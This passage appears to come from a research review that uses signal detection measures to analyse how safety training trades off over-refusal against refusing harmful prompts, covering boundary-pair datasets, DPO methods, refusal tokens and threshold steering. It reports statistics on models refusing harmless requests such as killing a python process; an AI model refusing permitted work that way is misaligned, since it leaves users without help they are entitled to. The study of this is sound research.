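Another comparison added the same 250 look-alikes, with helpful answers, to the ordinary fine-tuning data. This raised d′ by less than 0.2 in the Qwen models and lowered it slightly in Llama, so how the examples are used in training seems to matter. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the contrastive stage also included 500 extra toxic prompts.

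The gains in d′ are larger than sampling error can explain, but the published results don't include the spread across training runs, and one model in the Arabic study varied a great deal between runs. The method also lowered Llama's accuracy from 56% to 51% on a set of hard science questions and from 45% to 39% on another science test.

### Training mixes that carry information

The prediction that changing the mix of examples moves only the threshold assumes that the added examples resemble the existing ones. Adding examples from near the boundary also shows the model where the boundary is.

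Xue and colleagues provide the clearest case. They trained a Llama model on a mix that included 248 harmless prompts rewritten from harmful ones, then tested it on harmful prompts and the hardest harmless ones. The model became better at telling the two apart, with d′ rising from about zero to 1.2, and also stricter, with c falling from 1.0 to −0.8.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) takes a similar approach to political requests. It defines the boundary with pairs of prompts, one harmful and one benign, that share a topic and differ only in what the user wants to do. A model can't tell the two apart by topic, so it has to learn to use intent. If all the harmful prompts were about elections and all the benign ones about gardening, the model would learn to refuse questions about elections.

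The model's own reasoning can also provide evidence. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, report that training models to reason before they answer eases the trade-off between the two refusal errors but doesn't remove its cause. A model that reasons first can notice that a "python process" is a computer program, but it can't determine facts that are missing from the conversation, such as whether a user who claims to defend a network really does.

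The balance of harmful and harmless prompts isn't the only feature of a dataset that matters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, split a set of DPO pairs into halves with equal shares of safe and unsafe requests. In one half, the model's output depended on the prompt to a similar degree for the preferred and rejected answers. In the other, the degrees differed more. Mistral-7B scored 4% higher on XSTest after training on the first half than after training on the second, even though the gap between its implicit rewards grew less. The mix of requests can't explain this difference, but a single safety score doesn't show which refusal error improved.

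### Methods that report one side

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* also trains on prompts near the boundary, but uses only harmless ones. It finds them by comparing each candidate's internal representation with the direction that leads from toxic prompts to prompts that models wrongly refuse. DPO then trains the model on the 2,400 selected prompts, with GPT-4o's answer as the preferred response and the model's own as the rejected one.

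Refusals on the hard OR-Bench set improved only slightly, falling from 76.5% to 73.8% in LLaMA2 and from 52.3% to 49.5% in Qwen2.5. Randomly chosen prompts produced about half that reduction, and the difference between the two selections is about the size of the sampling error in a single rate.

The study doesn't report how often the model refused harmful prompts after training, so we can't calculate d′ or c. If d′ stayed the same, a model that had refused 95% of harmful prompts would now refuse about 94%, and a test would need thousands of harmful prompts to detect that drop. Training more likely shifted the threshold, because every training pair favours a helpful answer and none shows the model what it should still refuse.

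The gain from changing the form of refusals is much harder to explain as a threshold shift. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that giving only the reasons also helps when the examples are in the prompt instead of the training data. Models refused 76% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on 1,024 stock refusals, but about 27% after training on reasons alone. A threshold shift large enough to explain that gap would have cut a 95% refusal rate on harmful prompts to about 63%, yet safety stayed about the same. Most of the improvement must therefore be sharper discrimination, equivalent to a rise in d′ of about 1.3 if refusals of harmful prompts really stayed level.

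The counting method could inflate that figure. A model that has learned only reasons may respond to a harmless prompt with a warning instead of a stock apology, and a search for refusal phrases could count the warning as help. Publishing refusals and partial refusals for both kinds of prompt would show how much of the gain is real.

### Adjusting the threshold after training

When the model already ranks requests well, moving the threshold is the right fix, and it doesn't require retraining. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a way to fine-tune a model so that its threshold can be adjusted later. In the training data, every refusal begins with a special marker and every other answer begins with a different one. The model learns to choose a marker first, so the probability of the refusal marker is a single score that a developer can compare with any cut-off. With ordinary fine-tuning, the probability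 of refusing is spread across many possible wordings.

The developer can then calculate the cut-off from the base rate and the costs. In the earlier example with k = 9.9, if the marker's probability is accurate for the training mix, the cut-off should be 91% when the training data has equal numbers of refusals and helpful answers, and 34% when it has 19 helpful answers per refusal. If traffic or costs change later, the developer only has to recalculate the cut-off.

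The method can also use a separate marker for each of five categories of refusal. This allows a low cut-off for one category and a higher one for another, which isn't possible with a single penalty for unsafe answers. But the model only learns to associate each marker with the text that follows, so it may write a refusal marker and then answer anyway. The marker also comes before the answer, so the cut-off separates requests and can't take account of how dangerous the finished answer would be.

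A developer still has to know which way to move the threshold. When Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting, using five tests, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test, often because the model was already too ready to act. When they chose the direction and strength from 50 labelled examples of each test, only one combination got worse. Where the test had a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked about as well as steering.

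Fifty examples were enough because both kinds of case were common in those tests. If 1% of real requests are harmful, about 60% of random samples of 50 will contain none. A developer would have to search for harmful requests and then correct for their overrepresentation in the sample.

Moving the threshold can't correct a model that ranks a harmless request as more in need of refusal than a harmful one. Suppose a model gives "How to kill a python process" a 40% probability of needing a refusal, and a politely worded request for help with stalking 20%. With a threshold of 50%, the model answers both. At 30% it refuses only the harmless one, and at 10% it refuses both. The model has to learn that the stalking request is more dangerous before it can handle both correctly at any threshold.
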